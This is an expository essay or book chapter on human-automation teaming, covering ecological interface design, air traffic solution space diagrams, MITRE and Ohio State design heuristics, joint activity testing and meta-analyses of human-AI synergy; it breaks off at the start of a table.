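Pilots and air traffic controllers need to know where an aircraft can safely go. In 1938, Gibson and Laurence Crooks similarly argued that a driver steers within a "field of safe travel", the region ahead that the car can enter without hitting anything, and compares it with the distance needed to stop.

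*Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) describes aviation displays from Delft University of Technology that draw such regions. One shows how steeply the aircraft can climb, straight ahead or in a turn, over a picture of the terrain in front of it, so the pilot can see whether the aircraft will clear a ridge. Another marks the area of the map where a pilot can place a new waypoint and still arrive on time. Neither display helps much with diagnosing a broken component, but pilots generally work around a failure, land and leave the diagnosis to mechanics.

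These displays mostly cover a single span of time. The terrain display covers the next few seconds or minutes, while the waypoint display may cover hours. A pilot who turns away from a mountain will eventually need to know whether there is enough fuel for the longer route. Van Paassen and colleagues had not yet designed a display that combined both time spans.

For controllers, the Delft group developed the solution space diagram, which displays the headings and speeds that would keep an aircraft clear of the others. Suppose that aircraft A and B are at the same altitude, *d* nautical miles apart, and must stay at least five miles apart. The diagram follows from four steps:

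1. Subtract B's velocity from A's, which gives A's motion as seen from B.
2. Draw a circle with a radius of five miles around B. If A's relative motion points into this circle, the aircraft will come too close unless one of them changes course or speed.
3. Find all the directions that lead into the circle. They form a wedge whose half-angle α satisfies sin α = 5/*d*.
4. Add B's velocity back, which moves the wedge to cover the velocities that A itself must avoid.

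The controller sees a ring around aircraft A in which direction shows heading and distance from the centre shows speed. An arrow shows A's current velocity, and each nearby aircraft adds a triangle to the ring. The triangle is about 29 degrees wide for an aircraft 20 miles away and about 14 degrees wide for one 40 miles away, so closer aircraft rule out more choices. If the arrow ends in a triangle, the controller has to move it out. Any clear part of the ring is safe, so the controller can choose between a small turn, a change of speed and a wider margin.

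In 2024, the Maastricht control centre, which handles high-altitude traffic, began using a tool based on this idea. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) reports that displays of this kind have helped controllers in experiments but do not necessarily make traffic more efficient. This makes sense because a display that marks every safe choice doesn't show the controller which is best.

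### Judging the machine's choice

The same diagram can help a person supervise automation. If a program recommends turning 20 degrees left, the controller can look at where the arrow would then end. The turn is unsafe if the arrow would end inside a triangle, however convincing the program's reasoning, and safe if it would end in a clear area, even if the controller would never have thought of it. The controller can therefore check the recommendation without following the calculation.

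This check can fail when the program and the display use the same data. If B reports a position 7.5 miles behind its true one, the program may recommend an unsafe course, and the diagram will show B's triangle in the wrong place, making the course look clear. The controller can detect the error only by comparing the diagram with an independent source, such as the radar picture.

Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues tested whether people would notice this error. Their 16 participants were students and staff at Delft who knew the diagram, but none was a professional controller. They supervised a program that made four recommendations in each run of about three minutes. The program carried out each recommendation after 30 seconds unless the participant rejected it. In runs with a fault, three of the four recommendations were wrong.

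All participants had the solution space diagram, and half could also click on a triangle to highlight the aircraft that caused it, or point at an aircraft to highlight its triangle. In complex traffic, more of the participants with these links found the faulty aircraft and explained what was wrong with its position. The difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.046), and the researchers tested many other measures, so it could easily be a chance result. In simpler traffic there was no significant difference.

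Finding the fault did not reliably lead people to reject the advice. Both groups accepted many wrong recommendations, and the links did not change this significantly. This was partly because participants could steer an aircraft only after it had received advice. Ten of the 16 used the accept and reject buttons mainly to gain control, and "accept" was the more convenient button. Altogether they gave 349 commands, when 256 would have been enough. Accepting a recommendation therefore did not always mean agreeing with it.

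Borst and colleagues pointed out that a display of all the safe actions helps people judge the machine's choice, but also shows them alternatives that they may prefer. If both choices are equally safe, overriding the machine may waste effort and make the traffic harder to predict. The experiment cannot show how much the diagram itself helps people detect bad advice, because nobody worked without it. Measuring that would require a group with only the radar picture and the program's recommendation.

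Zou and Borst (2026), in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, surveyed air traffic controllers and drone experts about what information they want when supervising automated drone traffic. In normal operations, they generally preferred information about the traffic and the machine's decisions to details of how the algorithm worked. They considered transparency most important when the automation failed. The survey collected opinions about proposed displays, and people do not always perform best with the displays they prefer.

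Zou and Borst also describe two European projects that tested explanations of AI advice on air traffic controllers. In MAHALO, which studied advice for resolving conflicts between aircraft, controllers saw the recommended heading and speed alone, with the solution space diagram, or with the diagram and a written explanation. They accepted advice tailored to their own preferences more readily than transparent advice. But controllers are supposed to reject bad advice, so greater acceptance is an improvement only if the advice is good. In ARTIMATION, controllers under time pressure preferred to see only the recommendation, though they thought explanations would be useful in training and should remain available on request.

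Showing an algorithm's inner workings can also help. Zou and Borst (2025), in *Algorithmic transparency in path planning*, gave 40 non-experts increasingly detailed pictures of how programs search for a route. More detail generally helped people understand the programs more accurately and confidently, but some levels confused them, especially when a program did something unexpected. Knowing how a program searches is useful to someone who has to improve it, but a controller with 30 seconds to answer mainly needs to know whether the route is safe.

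Zou and colleagues have since built a route planner that searches the same spaces of safe actions that controllers see. In a simulated Dutch sector, its fastest version found a route in about three milliseconds on average, so a controller could change a condition and see the new route immediately. With 20 aircraft, this version found a conflict-free route 98.95% of the time. They have not yet tested whether controllers understand the planner's routes better or notice its mistakes.

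### Sensors, margins and the cost of analysis

Some objections rest on a misunderstanding of what an ecological interface is. *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* (2018) argues that its title question cannot be answered, because the approach is a process for finding useful representations and does not prescribe a form. A funnel suits a display for a reservoir but would make no sense in one for aircraft. Borst and his co-authors also reject the expectation that these displays are self-explanatory. Citing *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek, 2014), they say that people always need some training to use one well. In the 2014 paper, Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek expect the label "ecological" to matter less as designers concentrate on helping people think productively.

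A more serious objection is the display's **dependence on sensors**. The mass balance needs three measurements, and if the inlet meter reads 10% low, the funnel will tilt even though nothing is wrong with the plant. Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson compared ecological and conventional displays with either minimal or full instrumentation. The ecological display with full instrumentation gave the best diagnosis of failures, but they warned that minimal instrumentation might compromise it.

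Designers can reply that a bad sensor often contradicts the others, and a display of their relationships makes the contradiction easier to see. St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, also found that people reached their targets faster with an ecological display at every level of sensor noise tested. This is reassuring about fluctuating readings, but is weaker evidence about sensors that are stuck or missing. An ecological display may also require more sensors, and a plant owner should include their cost when comparing it with a conventional display.

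Even perfect sensors cannot make up for something the analyst left out, so the user has to "trust the designer", as Vicente and Rasmussen put it. For example, tension in the shoelaces would reveal a break, but none of the 15 meters measures it.

**People may work closer to the limits** when they can see exactly where the limits are. A controller who used to keep aircraft eight miles apart because the distance was hard to judge might accept 5.5 miles when the diagram marks it as safe. Traffic would flow better, but an unexpected gust or a late turn would leave less room to recover. Zou and colleagues suggest adding a buffer to the required separation and possibly letting controllers adjust it, since controllers already allow for uncertainty this way. With a two-mile buffer, the diagram would treat anything under seven miles as unsafe. If controllers learn that the true limit is five miles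 and treat the other two as spare, they will again work close to the limit, so the display should probably distinguish the legal minimum from the margin.

**Benefits depend on how people use the display.** In the six-month DURESS study, participants who thought about what the display showed developed a deeper understanding of the plant. Someone who only learned to line up the shapes could end up with shallow knowledge and do no better than with the conventional diagram. In the air traffic experiment, three participants started from the triangles near the recommended course and traced them to aircraft, which was the quickest way to check the advice. Two of the three rejected most of the wrong recommendations.

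Training with the display does not automatically solve this. When Borst, Visser and colleagues trained students in air traffic control with an ecological display and then took it away, the students performed no differently overall from other students, although the training had changed how they thought about the traffic. An instructor could ask trainees to explain why a shape has changed, and occasionally give them a fault that looks like a familiar one but has a different cause.

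The analysis takes a lot of work. DURESS needs only a few equations, but a real power plant has thousands of components, and each new display also needs testing. Some of this work can be reused. The Delft researchers analysed how pilots keep their distance from other aircraft, then adapted that analysis for controllers, and later used the same idea of a solution space in the route planner. The effort is easier to justify for a problem that many control centres share than for a single unusual plant.

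The return is also hard to estimate from past results. McIlroy and Stanton (2015) reviewed more than two decades of applications and found that designers used the framework in different ways. A display's success may be due as much to the designer's talent as to the method, so a buyer should test the display itself with the people who will use it, including on faults that its designers did not choose.

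## From principles to engineering requirements

A principle such as "the system should be observable" gives a supplier little guidance on what to build, and a buyer could hardly use it to prove that the supplier had failed to deliver. Several groups have therefore rewritten the principles of joint activity as requirements, checklists and procedures for the people who build machines.

### The MITRE guide

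Researchers at MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government, complained in *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance* (McDermott, Walker and colleagues, 2017) that studies of people and automation were not influencing the military systems the government bought. Programme managers and engineers mostly did not know the research. Designers talked about "transparency", but it was unclear what a system had to do to achieve it. The team screened 76 papers, summarised 39 of them and sorted the advice into ten themes.

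The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) later provided a full set of requirements. The table lists the themes with examples based on the guide.

| Theme | Example |
|---|---|
| Observability | A navigation app shows that it is changing the route because of an accident ahead |
| Predictability | A light tells the pilot that the autopilot will start to descend when it meets the glide path |
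| Directing attention | Two arrowheads on a pilot's display move together as an automatic pull-up approaches |
| Exploring the solution space | A planning program asks whether the user has considered moving a ground unit |
| Adaptability | A digital co-pilot offers a new plan when circumstances change |
| Directability | An operator changes which sensors the system monitors first |
| Calibrated trust | A targeting system reports that it is 99% accurate over land but misses 22% of targets over water |
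| Common ground | A planner and a program each list the three biggest threats where the other can see them |
| Information presentation | A weather display shows how humidity has changed, as well as its current value |
| Design process | Engineers treat a design as a hypothesis and revise it after trials with users |

Christoffersen and Woods or Klein and colleagues had already covered about half of these. The main additions are calibrated trust, which means relying on a machine only as much as it deserves in a given situation, and exploring the solution space, which means comparing several plans before choosing one.

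The general requirements are deliberately vague because they have to cover everything from robots to planning software. Engineers make them specific by interviewing people who do the work. The guide recommends interviewing at least three to five experts for each role, for about 90 minutes each. The interviewer describes the planned machine, asks what is hard about the job now, and then asks about particular events, such as a time when the expert had to improvise. Analysts then label each useful statement with its themes.

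In interviews about an army planning tool, one person wanted to be able to override the program's route analysis. An intelligence officer would know that a dry creek bed may be impassable after three days of rain. An engineer working only from the principle of directability would probably have provided some kind of override, but might not have thought to let the officer mark one stretch of ground as closed.

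### From directability to a telescope dome

The guide shows how to turn the principle of directability into requirements for a telescope that runs itself. The general requirement is that the operator can redirect the automation's tasks to achieve operational goals. The engineers then use the interviews to identify these tasks and write a requirement for each one. The operator must be able to change the telescope's sky-scanning pattern, and to redirect the system if it starts to close the dome.

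A tester can check the dome requirement by triggering a closure and asking an operator to stop it. But the requirement sets no time limit. If the dome takes 40 seconds to close and the operator needs 50 seconds to find the command, the supplier can still argue that the capability exists.

It also leaves open whether the operator may keep the dome open in the rain. One general requirement is that automation must not stop people from exceeding normal limits when they think it necessary, and another is that the machine should keep itself safe even if it receives incorrect information. McDermott and colleagues warn that the requirements may contradict each other, because no single system is meant to meet them all. The buyer has to decide which of these two matters more for this telescope, and the operators may not be the people who would pay for rain damage to the mirror.

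The guide also includes a questionnaire for judging an existing system. The researchers tried it in 2017 on Advanced IMPACT, a prototype for commanding groups of uncrewed vehicles, and found gaps. For example, a progress bar showed what the software was working on, but some missions started automatically and appeared in a list with no reason given. A vehicle with a failed sensor carried on until the operator noticed. The researchers also found that people's written answers got shorter and less useful as the questionnaire went on, so they recommended asking the questions aloud.

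This is reasonable evidence that the questions help people find faults. The trial did not compare systems built with and without the requirements, so it cannot show whether the guide leads to better systems.

### Ten requirements and fourteen heuristics

In *Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics* (2023), Morey, Walli and colleagues at Ohio State University observed that forty years of cognitive systems engineering had produced plenty of advice but little large-scale change. They blamed this partly on poor translation of the advice into language designers could use. They proposed ten "partial and preliminary" requirements for machines as a first step towards heuristics, or rules of thumb for judging a design.

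Two years later, *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) presented the fourteen heuristics, grouped by five kinds of thinking that a team has to do.

| Function | What the design should do |
|---|---|
| Event detection | Make signals easy to identify and tell apart; arrange data so that unusual events form visible patterns |
| Sensemaking | Match the complexity and uncertainty of the real situation; show data alongside past values, forecasts and related data |
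| Adaptability | Interrupt no more forcefully than necessary; let people take full control; let them become more or less involved as the work requires |
| Shifting perspective | Show the big picture and the details together; make it easy to move between views |
| Coordination | Explain how the machine generally works; explain its current decision; show its mode and what will change it; make its next actions predictable; reveal where it misreads the world |

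The ten requirements were about what a machine must do, whereas most of the fourteen heuristics are about what a display must show. The heuristics are therefore easier to apply to a reviewer's screen, but they leave out part of the Basic Compact. For instance, none of them is about a machine noticing that a person is overloaded, although the MITRE guide has requirements for this.

The heuristics are more precise than the principles about how strongly a machine should intervene. Jalaeian and colleagues rank the options from weakest to strongest: doing nothing, displaying, highlighting, recommending, interrupting, blocking the user's work, and taking over. They advise designers to choose cautiously, because a mistaken intervention does more harm when it is more forceful. On this scale, the flight-planning program that only let pilots sketch routes was displaying information, the version that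 suggested a route unasked was recommending, and a telescope that closes its own dome is taking over.

Another heuristic limits how much other work people can have. They should be able to do the task without relying fully on the automation, and they need time to monitor it and step in. An employer who installs automation and then gives each operator three times as many machines to watch may violate this heuristic even if the display stays the same.

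The last heuristic concerns mistakes that the machine cannot detect. If mud covers a self-driving car's camera, the car may register obstacles on a clear road with no sign that anything is wrong. A display that put the camera image next to the detected obstacles would let a person see the mud.

Explanations are harder to judge. Under the heuristics, the machine should explain how and why it is making its current decision, but a language model's explanation may be incomplete, and a reviewer could still give it a high score.

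The researchers revised the heuristics after two rounds of use. Eight practitioners first applied an early version, based on the ten requirements, to five designs. Thirteen others then each scored two technologies from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied), gave reasons and commented on the wording. This tested whether people could understand and use the heuristics, but not whether designs with higher scores work better. Jalaeian and colleagues say the set still needs empirical evaluation. Joint activity testing, which measures how people and machines perform together, could provide that evaluation.

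### Digital assistants in aviation

The MITRE guide is for specialists who already know how to interview experts. The SafeTeam Consortium, a European group that included an airline, research institutes and Spain's aviation safety agency, wrote for engineers without that background. It hoped to give them 80% of the benefit for 20% of the effort, but it did not measure either figure.

The procedure has three phases. Engineers first break the current work into tasks and note who does each one. They then redraw the tasks to include the new assistant, guided by seven principles. Finally, they list what could go wrong with each new or changed task and how the design might prevent it. The consortium took observability, predictability and directability from coactive design and built them into the principles and the questions about risk. Directability is one of the seven principles, and the other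 two mostly fall under a principle about sharing status and intentions.

Two teams used early versions while designing assistants, one for en-route air traffic and one to predict unstable approaches. An approach is unstable when, for example, the aircraft nears the runway too fast or off its proper path. The crew should then abandon the landing and go around.

In the worked example, the engineers found that the approach assistant's predictions would affect several tasks pilots already do, such as monitoring speed and announcing deviations. A false alarm could cause an unnecessary go-around, which has its own risks. A missed warning could make a dangerous approach look safe, and the monitoring pilot might become complacent. The engineers proposed regular training and suitable alert limits to address complacency and nuisance alerts. For false predictions, probably the most serious risk, they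 wrote "To be decided" under design considerations.

The procedure therefore helped the engineers find the problem but not solve it. Its table also records less than an interdependence analysis, because it lists which tasks affect each other but not how well each party could do or help with a task. An engineer could complete the table without asking whether a pilot can check the prediction.

The consortium had doubts about coactive design, which needs an expensive task analysis before it can start. The consortium's own procedure also starts with a task analysis, but a simpler one with at most five levels. The consortium also warned that support designed for today's job may become inadequate as employers give operators more to do, which is equally true of its own method. The final version of that method was still untested when the consortium published it in 2023.

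### When software fails

Software companies automate much of the work of keeping websites and other services running, such as restarting failed servers and moving traffic away from overloaded ones. Courtney Nash used the VOID to study what happens when this automation goes wrong. *Understanding Software Failures Through Incident Report Analysis* (2025) describes the VOID as a community-curated collection of public incident reports.

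In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) searched more than 10,000 incident reports for terms such as "automated", "load balancer" and "retry storm", and found 459. After reading and coding these, Nash kept 189 and classified them by the role automation played, such as detecting the problem, contributing to it or hindering the repair. People had to intervene to resolve about 75% of the incidents.

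The way Nash selected the reports limits what this figure means. Companies choose which incidents to make public, and if a program restarts a server before any customer notices, there is usually nothing to report. If automation had fixed another 1,000 unreported faults on its own at the same companies, people would have intervened in about 142 of 1,189 cases, or 12%. The search could also have missed reports that described automation in other words or did not mention it.

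There is also no comparison with incidents that did not involve automation. If people had to resolve 75% of those too, we could conclude little about automation in particular from the figure. The VOID (2024) called on the software industry to rethink its automation strategies, but this percentage alone cannot justify that.

The study does support a narrower conclusion, that when automation is involved in an incident serious enough for a company to write about, people usually have to finish the repair. Engineers should therefore design for that situation. Nash ended by showing software engineers the ten challenges from Klein and colleagues. But the study did not record whether the automation in each incident was observable or directable, so it cannot show which of the ten, if met, would have helped.

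### What a checklist leaves out

The principles are useful because they make a designer think about how one party's work depends on another's, which a checklist can let the designer skip. Jalaeian and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of automation that did not defer to people. But a reviewer who asked only whether pilots could override MCAS would have answered yes, because of the cutout switches. The reviewer would also have had to ask whether a crew with several alarms sounding would recognise the problem in time, and what else the switches turned off. The full text of the heuristics mentions time, but a reviewer working through forty items may read only the headings.

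The usual argument for turning principles into requirements is that buyers and engineers act on requirements, so a principle that never becomes one has no effect. This is plausible, since a supplier working to a fixed price has little reason to build something the contract does not mention. But the evidence that poor translation keeps the principles from being used comes mostly from the judgement of the people doing the translating. Buyers may also have understood the principles and decided not to pay for them, in which case clearer wording will change little.

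A requirement can keep more of the principle if it specifies what people must be able to do with the machine. The telescope's buyer could require that operators doing their normal work, with no warning, stop the dome within ten seconds in at least 19 of 20 trials. A stop button hidden three menus down would probably fail this test. If operators could stop the dome within ten seconds only 80% of the time, the design would have about a 7% chance of passing. A design that worked 95% of the time would still fail the 20-trial test about one time in four, so a supplier would want more trials or a lower pass mark.

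Such a requirement takes more work to check than a list of features, and it covers only the situations in the trial. It also needs its reason written next to it, as McDermott and colleagues recommended in 2017. If the observatory later buys a dome that closes in eight seconds, an engineer who has only the number won't know to change the ten-second limit, which was set so that the operator could stop the dome before it shut.

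## Testing the joint system

If the telescope's operators stop the dome in 19 of 20 trials, all on calm, clear nights, the buyer doesn't learn how well they would stop it in a storm. Testing the machine without its users leaves out even more. The National Academies committee described a program that, under controlled conditions, detected diabetic eye disease about as accurately as specialists. It proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons researchers discovered only by going there.

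### What an average hides

Even when testers study people and machine together, averaging the results can hide a serious failure. Suppose a hospital compares two tools that help nurses recognise patients who are about to need emergency care. The table gives invented figures for how often nurses judge a patient correctly.

| Difficulty | Share of patients | No tool | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
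| 1 (easiest) | 60% | 90% | 97% | 95% |
| 2 | 20% | 85% | 96% | 92% |
| 3 | 12% | 80% | 93% | 87% |
| 4 | 6% | 74% | 70% | 81% |
| 5 (hardest) | 2% | 68% | 35% | 74% |
| Average over all patients | | 86% | 93% | 92% |

Tool A has the better average because it leads on the three easiest levels, which cover 92% of patients. At the hardest level, nurses do much worse with tool A than with no tool. Of every 10,000 patients, 200 are at that level, and nurses would misjudge 130 of them with tool A, 64 with no tool and 52 with tool B. If misjudging one of these patients is likely to be fatal, the hospital should probably buy tool B.

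### Joint activity testing

In 2020, researchers at Ohio State's Cognitive Systems Engineering Laboratory developed joint activity testing to find this kind of collapse. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, describe it as evaluating how people and machines perform together as the challenge increases. A test of the hospital's tools would go like this:

1. The testers choose cases that range from routine to very hard, such as past patients whose outcomes they know.
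2. They check that the machine does well on some cases, moderately on others and badly on the rest. If it does well on all of them, they look for harder ones.
3. Nurses assess the cases with the machine and, for comparison, without it.
4. The testers measure accuracy and, where it matters, speed.
5. They plot performance against challenge and look for where the line falls and how steeply.

In a 2020 conference paper, Morey and four co-authors proposed a way of analysing such graphs, which they called extensibility plots. The name comes from "graceful extensibility", Woods's term for the opposite of brittleness, a system's ability to stretch when events go beyond what it was prepared for.

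In the invented example, tool A's line falls only four points between levels 1 and 3, then 58 points between levels 3 and 5. Tool B's line falls 21 points altogether. Between levels 3 and 4, tool A's line also drops below the line for nurses with no tool. The hospital now knows roughly where tool A starts to do harm, and could switch off its predictions for such patients if it could identify them beforehand.

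Morey and Rayo also wanted testers to be able to predict performance on untested cases. This works if performance declines gradually. But a tester who stopped at level 3 and extended a straight line through tool A's results would expect nurses to get 89% right at level 5, when the true figure is 35%. The method therefore depends heavily on its second step, finding cases where the machine fails.

The testers should also rank the cases by difficulty before they see the results. If they ranked them afterwards by how badly people did, every line would slope downwards and the slope would mean very little. Ranking is difficult because a case that is easy for a nurse may be hard for an algorithm.

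### The nursing experiment

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods published a much larger test in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. It involved 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. The laboratory's earlier studies had mostly involved 20 to 30 people, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Each participant assessed ten historical intensive care patients from a screen that showed vital signs, laboratory results and basic details such as age, and rated their concern about each one on a scale up to 10. A good assessor would rate the emergencies high and the other patients low.

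The participants worked under four conditions:

- no help from AI;
- a prediction, shown as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care;
- annotations that highlighted relevant data on the patient's chart;
- both the prediction and the annotations.

The three researchers reported the main results in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, and annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. Rayo thought the prediction, a solid red bar, had overwhelmed any influence the annotations had.

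To get percentages such as 120% worse, the researchers divided the change in participants' concern by how well participants had told emergencies from other patients without AI. Suppose that, without AI, participants rated their concern at an average of 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of three points. If a misleading prediction lowered their concern about an emergency from 7 to 4, they would have done 100% worse, because they would be no more worried about that patient than about a non-emergency. A fall to 3.7 would be 110% worse. Doing 100% worse does not mean that participants made twice as many mistakes.

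The loss from misleading predictions was nearly twice the gain from accurate ones, but this does not show that people found misleading predictions more convincing. Suppose participants simply averaged their own rating with the algorithm's. If they would have rated an emergency 7, an accurate prediction of 95% (9.5 out of 10) would raise the rating to 8.25, a gain of 42%, while a misleading prediction of 5% would lower it to 3.75, a loss of 108%. A wrong prediction could move the rating further than a right one because their own judgement was already on the right side of the scale.

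Morey, Rayo and Woods suggest that the AI changed how participants thought about the patients. Participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong, and the researchers do not think participants had stopped trying or deliberately left the decision to the algorithm. This fits how the pilots examined the computer's route less critically than their own. But averaging would produce much the same ratings, so the ratings alone are weak evidence about what participants were thinking.

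The algorithm performed poorly on some patients whom participants assessed easily by themselves. A hospital that tested the nurses and the algorithm separately might expect the nurses to catch the algorithm's errors, but participants who saw a misleading prediction often missed them. This is the experiment's most useful result, because neither separate test would have revealed it.

An average would also have hidden the problem. If predictions improved performance by 60% for nine patients in ten and reduced it by 110% for the tenth, the average would still be a gain of about 43%. With these figures, the average would become a loss only if more than about 35% of the predictions were misleading. The researchers chose cases to cover a range of performance, so a hospital cannot use the experiment to estimate how often misleading predictions will occur.

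Rayo said that the number of participants gave the researchers high confidence in their findings. It does make the estimates for these ten patients precise, but testing many more nurses would add little information about other patients. Only 12 participants were licensed nurses, so the experiment also provides little evidence about whether experience protects people. Participants rated patients on a screen, whereas a nurse on a ward could go and look at the patient or ask a colleague.

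TDAI's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) sets out two minimum requirements that the researchers drew from the experiment. Organisations should test people and AI together, and include cases on which the AI does well, moderately and badly. The researchers admit that such tests are slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone. Software also changes often, and the National Academies committee wanted user testing before every update, especially one that affects how people interact with the system. A hospital could hardly recruit 462 people each time. It could rerun the algorithm on the old cases and bring the nurses back only if the predictions or the display had changed noticeably, but this would miss new errors on other patients.

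Participants would still have difficulty recognising a wrong prediction even if the algorithm were corrected on the cases it got wrong, so its next error would probably mislead them too.

### Better than either alone

The participants and the algorithm were good at different cases, so in principle they could have done better together than either did alone. Researchers call such a result synergy. Augmentation is a lower standard, requiring only that people do better with the AI than without it. A tool can meet that standard even when the organisation would have been better off letting the AI work alone.

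In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier results, covering 106 experiments from 74 papers. They compared each combination of people and AI with people alone and with whichever of the two had done better alone. Their measure of synergy was roughly

*g* = (*J* − max(*H*, *A*))/*s*

where *J*, *H* and *A* are the average scores of the combination, the people and the AI, and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means that the combination scored 2.3 points below the better of the two.

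The result depended on the task and on who was better at it. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), combinations of people and AI showed average losses on decision tasks and gains on content creation tasks. They usually outperformed both the people and the AI alone when the people were better than the AI, and fell short of the AI when it was better. This fits the earlier formula for a person who filters a machine's advice. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss, which left open whether the losses would disappear as AI improved.

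They have not disappeared so far. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with almost entirely new studies.

| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the experiments | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Comparisons with people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Average difference from people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Comparisons with the better of the two | 370 | 171 |
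| Average difference from the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Fewer than 9% of the new comparisons included the AI's performance alone. The other experiments can show that a tool helps people, but not whether people using the tool do better than the tool by itself. Results also varied widely across the 171 comparisons, so the average of −0.35 poorly predicts the result in any particular hospital or office. AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the three researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

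Part of the loss may come from comparing the combination with whichever party scored higher. If people and AI are equally good, the higher scorer in an experiment was probably a little lucky. With 50 independent measurements of each, the higher average would exceed the true one by about 0.08 standard deviations, so an equally good combination would seem slightly worse. This effect is too small to account for the whole result, and it matters much less when one party is clearly better.

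*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) offers one reason why synergy is rare. People and AI often rely on the same literature, data and assumptions, so they may make the same mistakes, and a second opinion with the same errors adds little. The nursing experiment suggests another reason. The participants did have different strengths, but they lost some of them when they saw the predictions.

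Experiments may also give people too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the original meta-analysis. In a typical study, people completed about 30 trials in one session without practising first or finding out whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. When people received explanations from the AI but no feedback, the human and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.3), though this estimate rests on 24 comparisons and the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the difference could have another cause.

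The new meta-analysis also found that combinations of people and AI did better when they divided a task between them than when they did not. This fits the idea behind coactive design, but it is only a correlation, and tasks that are easy to divide may differ in other ways.

Some pairings do achieve synergy. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly by themselves, and people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers. The much weaker Llama-3.1-8B also helped people, and the large gap between the two models' solo scores narrowed greatly when people worked with them. A company that chooses a model by its solo score might therefore pay a lot for a small improvement in joint performance.

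Joint scores should also take people's time into account. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab proposes "centaur evaluations", which treat the performance of a person and an AI as

*Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*)

where *K* is the computing budget and *L* is the minutes of human time. A pair that gets 95% of cases right in 20 minutes each may be less useful than one that gets 94% right in two. A nurse with six patients cannot spend 20 minutes on each alarm.

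### Feeling like a team

A questionnaire that could identify a good machine partner would take less work than experiments like these. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*. Their Perceived Cooperativity Scale turns joint activity theory into statements such as "I had the feeling that the agent could communicate its status to me", which people rate from 1 to 6 by how much they agree. They wrote 15 statements based on eight qualities of a good agent, including observability, directability and knowing its own limits, and later dropped one that worked poorly. Their Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about the team as a whole, the respondent's own contribution and the partner's.

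Attig and colleagues tested the scales on 409 people. In one study, 94 students played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and rely on limited hints. Each student played with another person, with a program that followed rules based on human play, and with a program that had learned by playing with the rule-based one. Another 182 people checked facts with four versions of a chatbot. The remaining 133 were drivers who rated Tesla's trip planner on the first scale only.

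The card players' average ratings were:

| Partner | Cooperativity | Team as a whole | Own contribution | Partner's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Rule-based program | 3.7 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Learning program | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 2.4 |

The scales clearly distinguish the two programs. The small difference between the human partner and the rule-based program is harder to interpret, because just before players filled in the questionnaire, the researchers told them whether their partner was human. Players rated their own contribution almost the same whoever they played with. Attig and colleagues suspect these ratings partly reflect people's generally favourable view of themselves, and say this part of the questionnaire probably needs revision.

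Answers to the cooperativity statements were highly consistent (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, averaged 0.93), and the statements seemed mostly to measure a single quality. The score correlated strongly (0.74) with how competent people thought their partner was. It is therefore reliable as an overall rating but less useful for diagnosis. A designer whose agent scores 2.4 learns that people found it uncooperative, but can't tell from the total score whether to improve its displays or its controls.

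Nobody has yet shown that these scores predict performance, and Attig and colleagues say that researchers still need to compare them with measures such as error rates. Earlier studies give reason to doubt that the scores do predict it. In *Who/What Is My Teammate?*, McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021) compared teams made up of people, AI or both. Teams of people performed worse than mixed teams but gave the highest ratings for how well they thought together. A 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, cited in AI Frontiers, found that software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20% faster. The tools have changed since then, but the study is a good reason to time people instead of asking them how fast they were.

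Records of what the parties do can reveal coordination problems that a questionnaire might miss. The National Academies committee described a 2018 study in which an AI teammate volunteered less information than human teammates did. Over time, the people on its team also volunteered less, and the team's coordination suffered. A researcher could see this change in the messages even if everyone reported that the team was working well.

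### Testing the principles themselves

A test of a finished product can show that people and machine perform badly together without showing which principle the design violates. To test a principle, researchers need two versions of a machine that differ only in how well they follow it. Of the theory's five central notions, only observability seems to have a substantial set of such experiments.

| Notion | What experimenters have varied | What else may explain the result |
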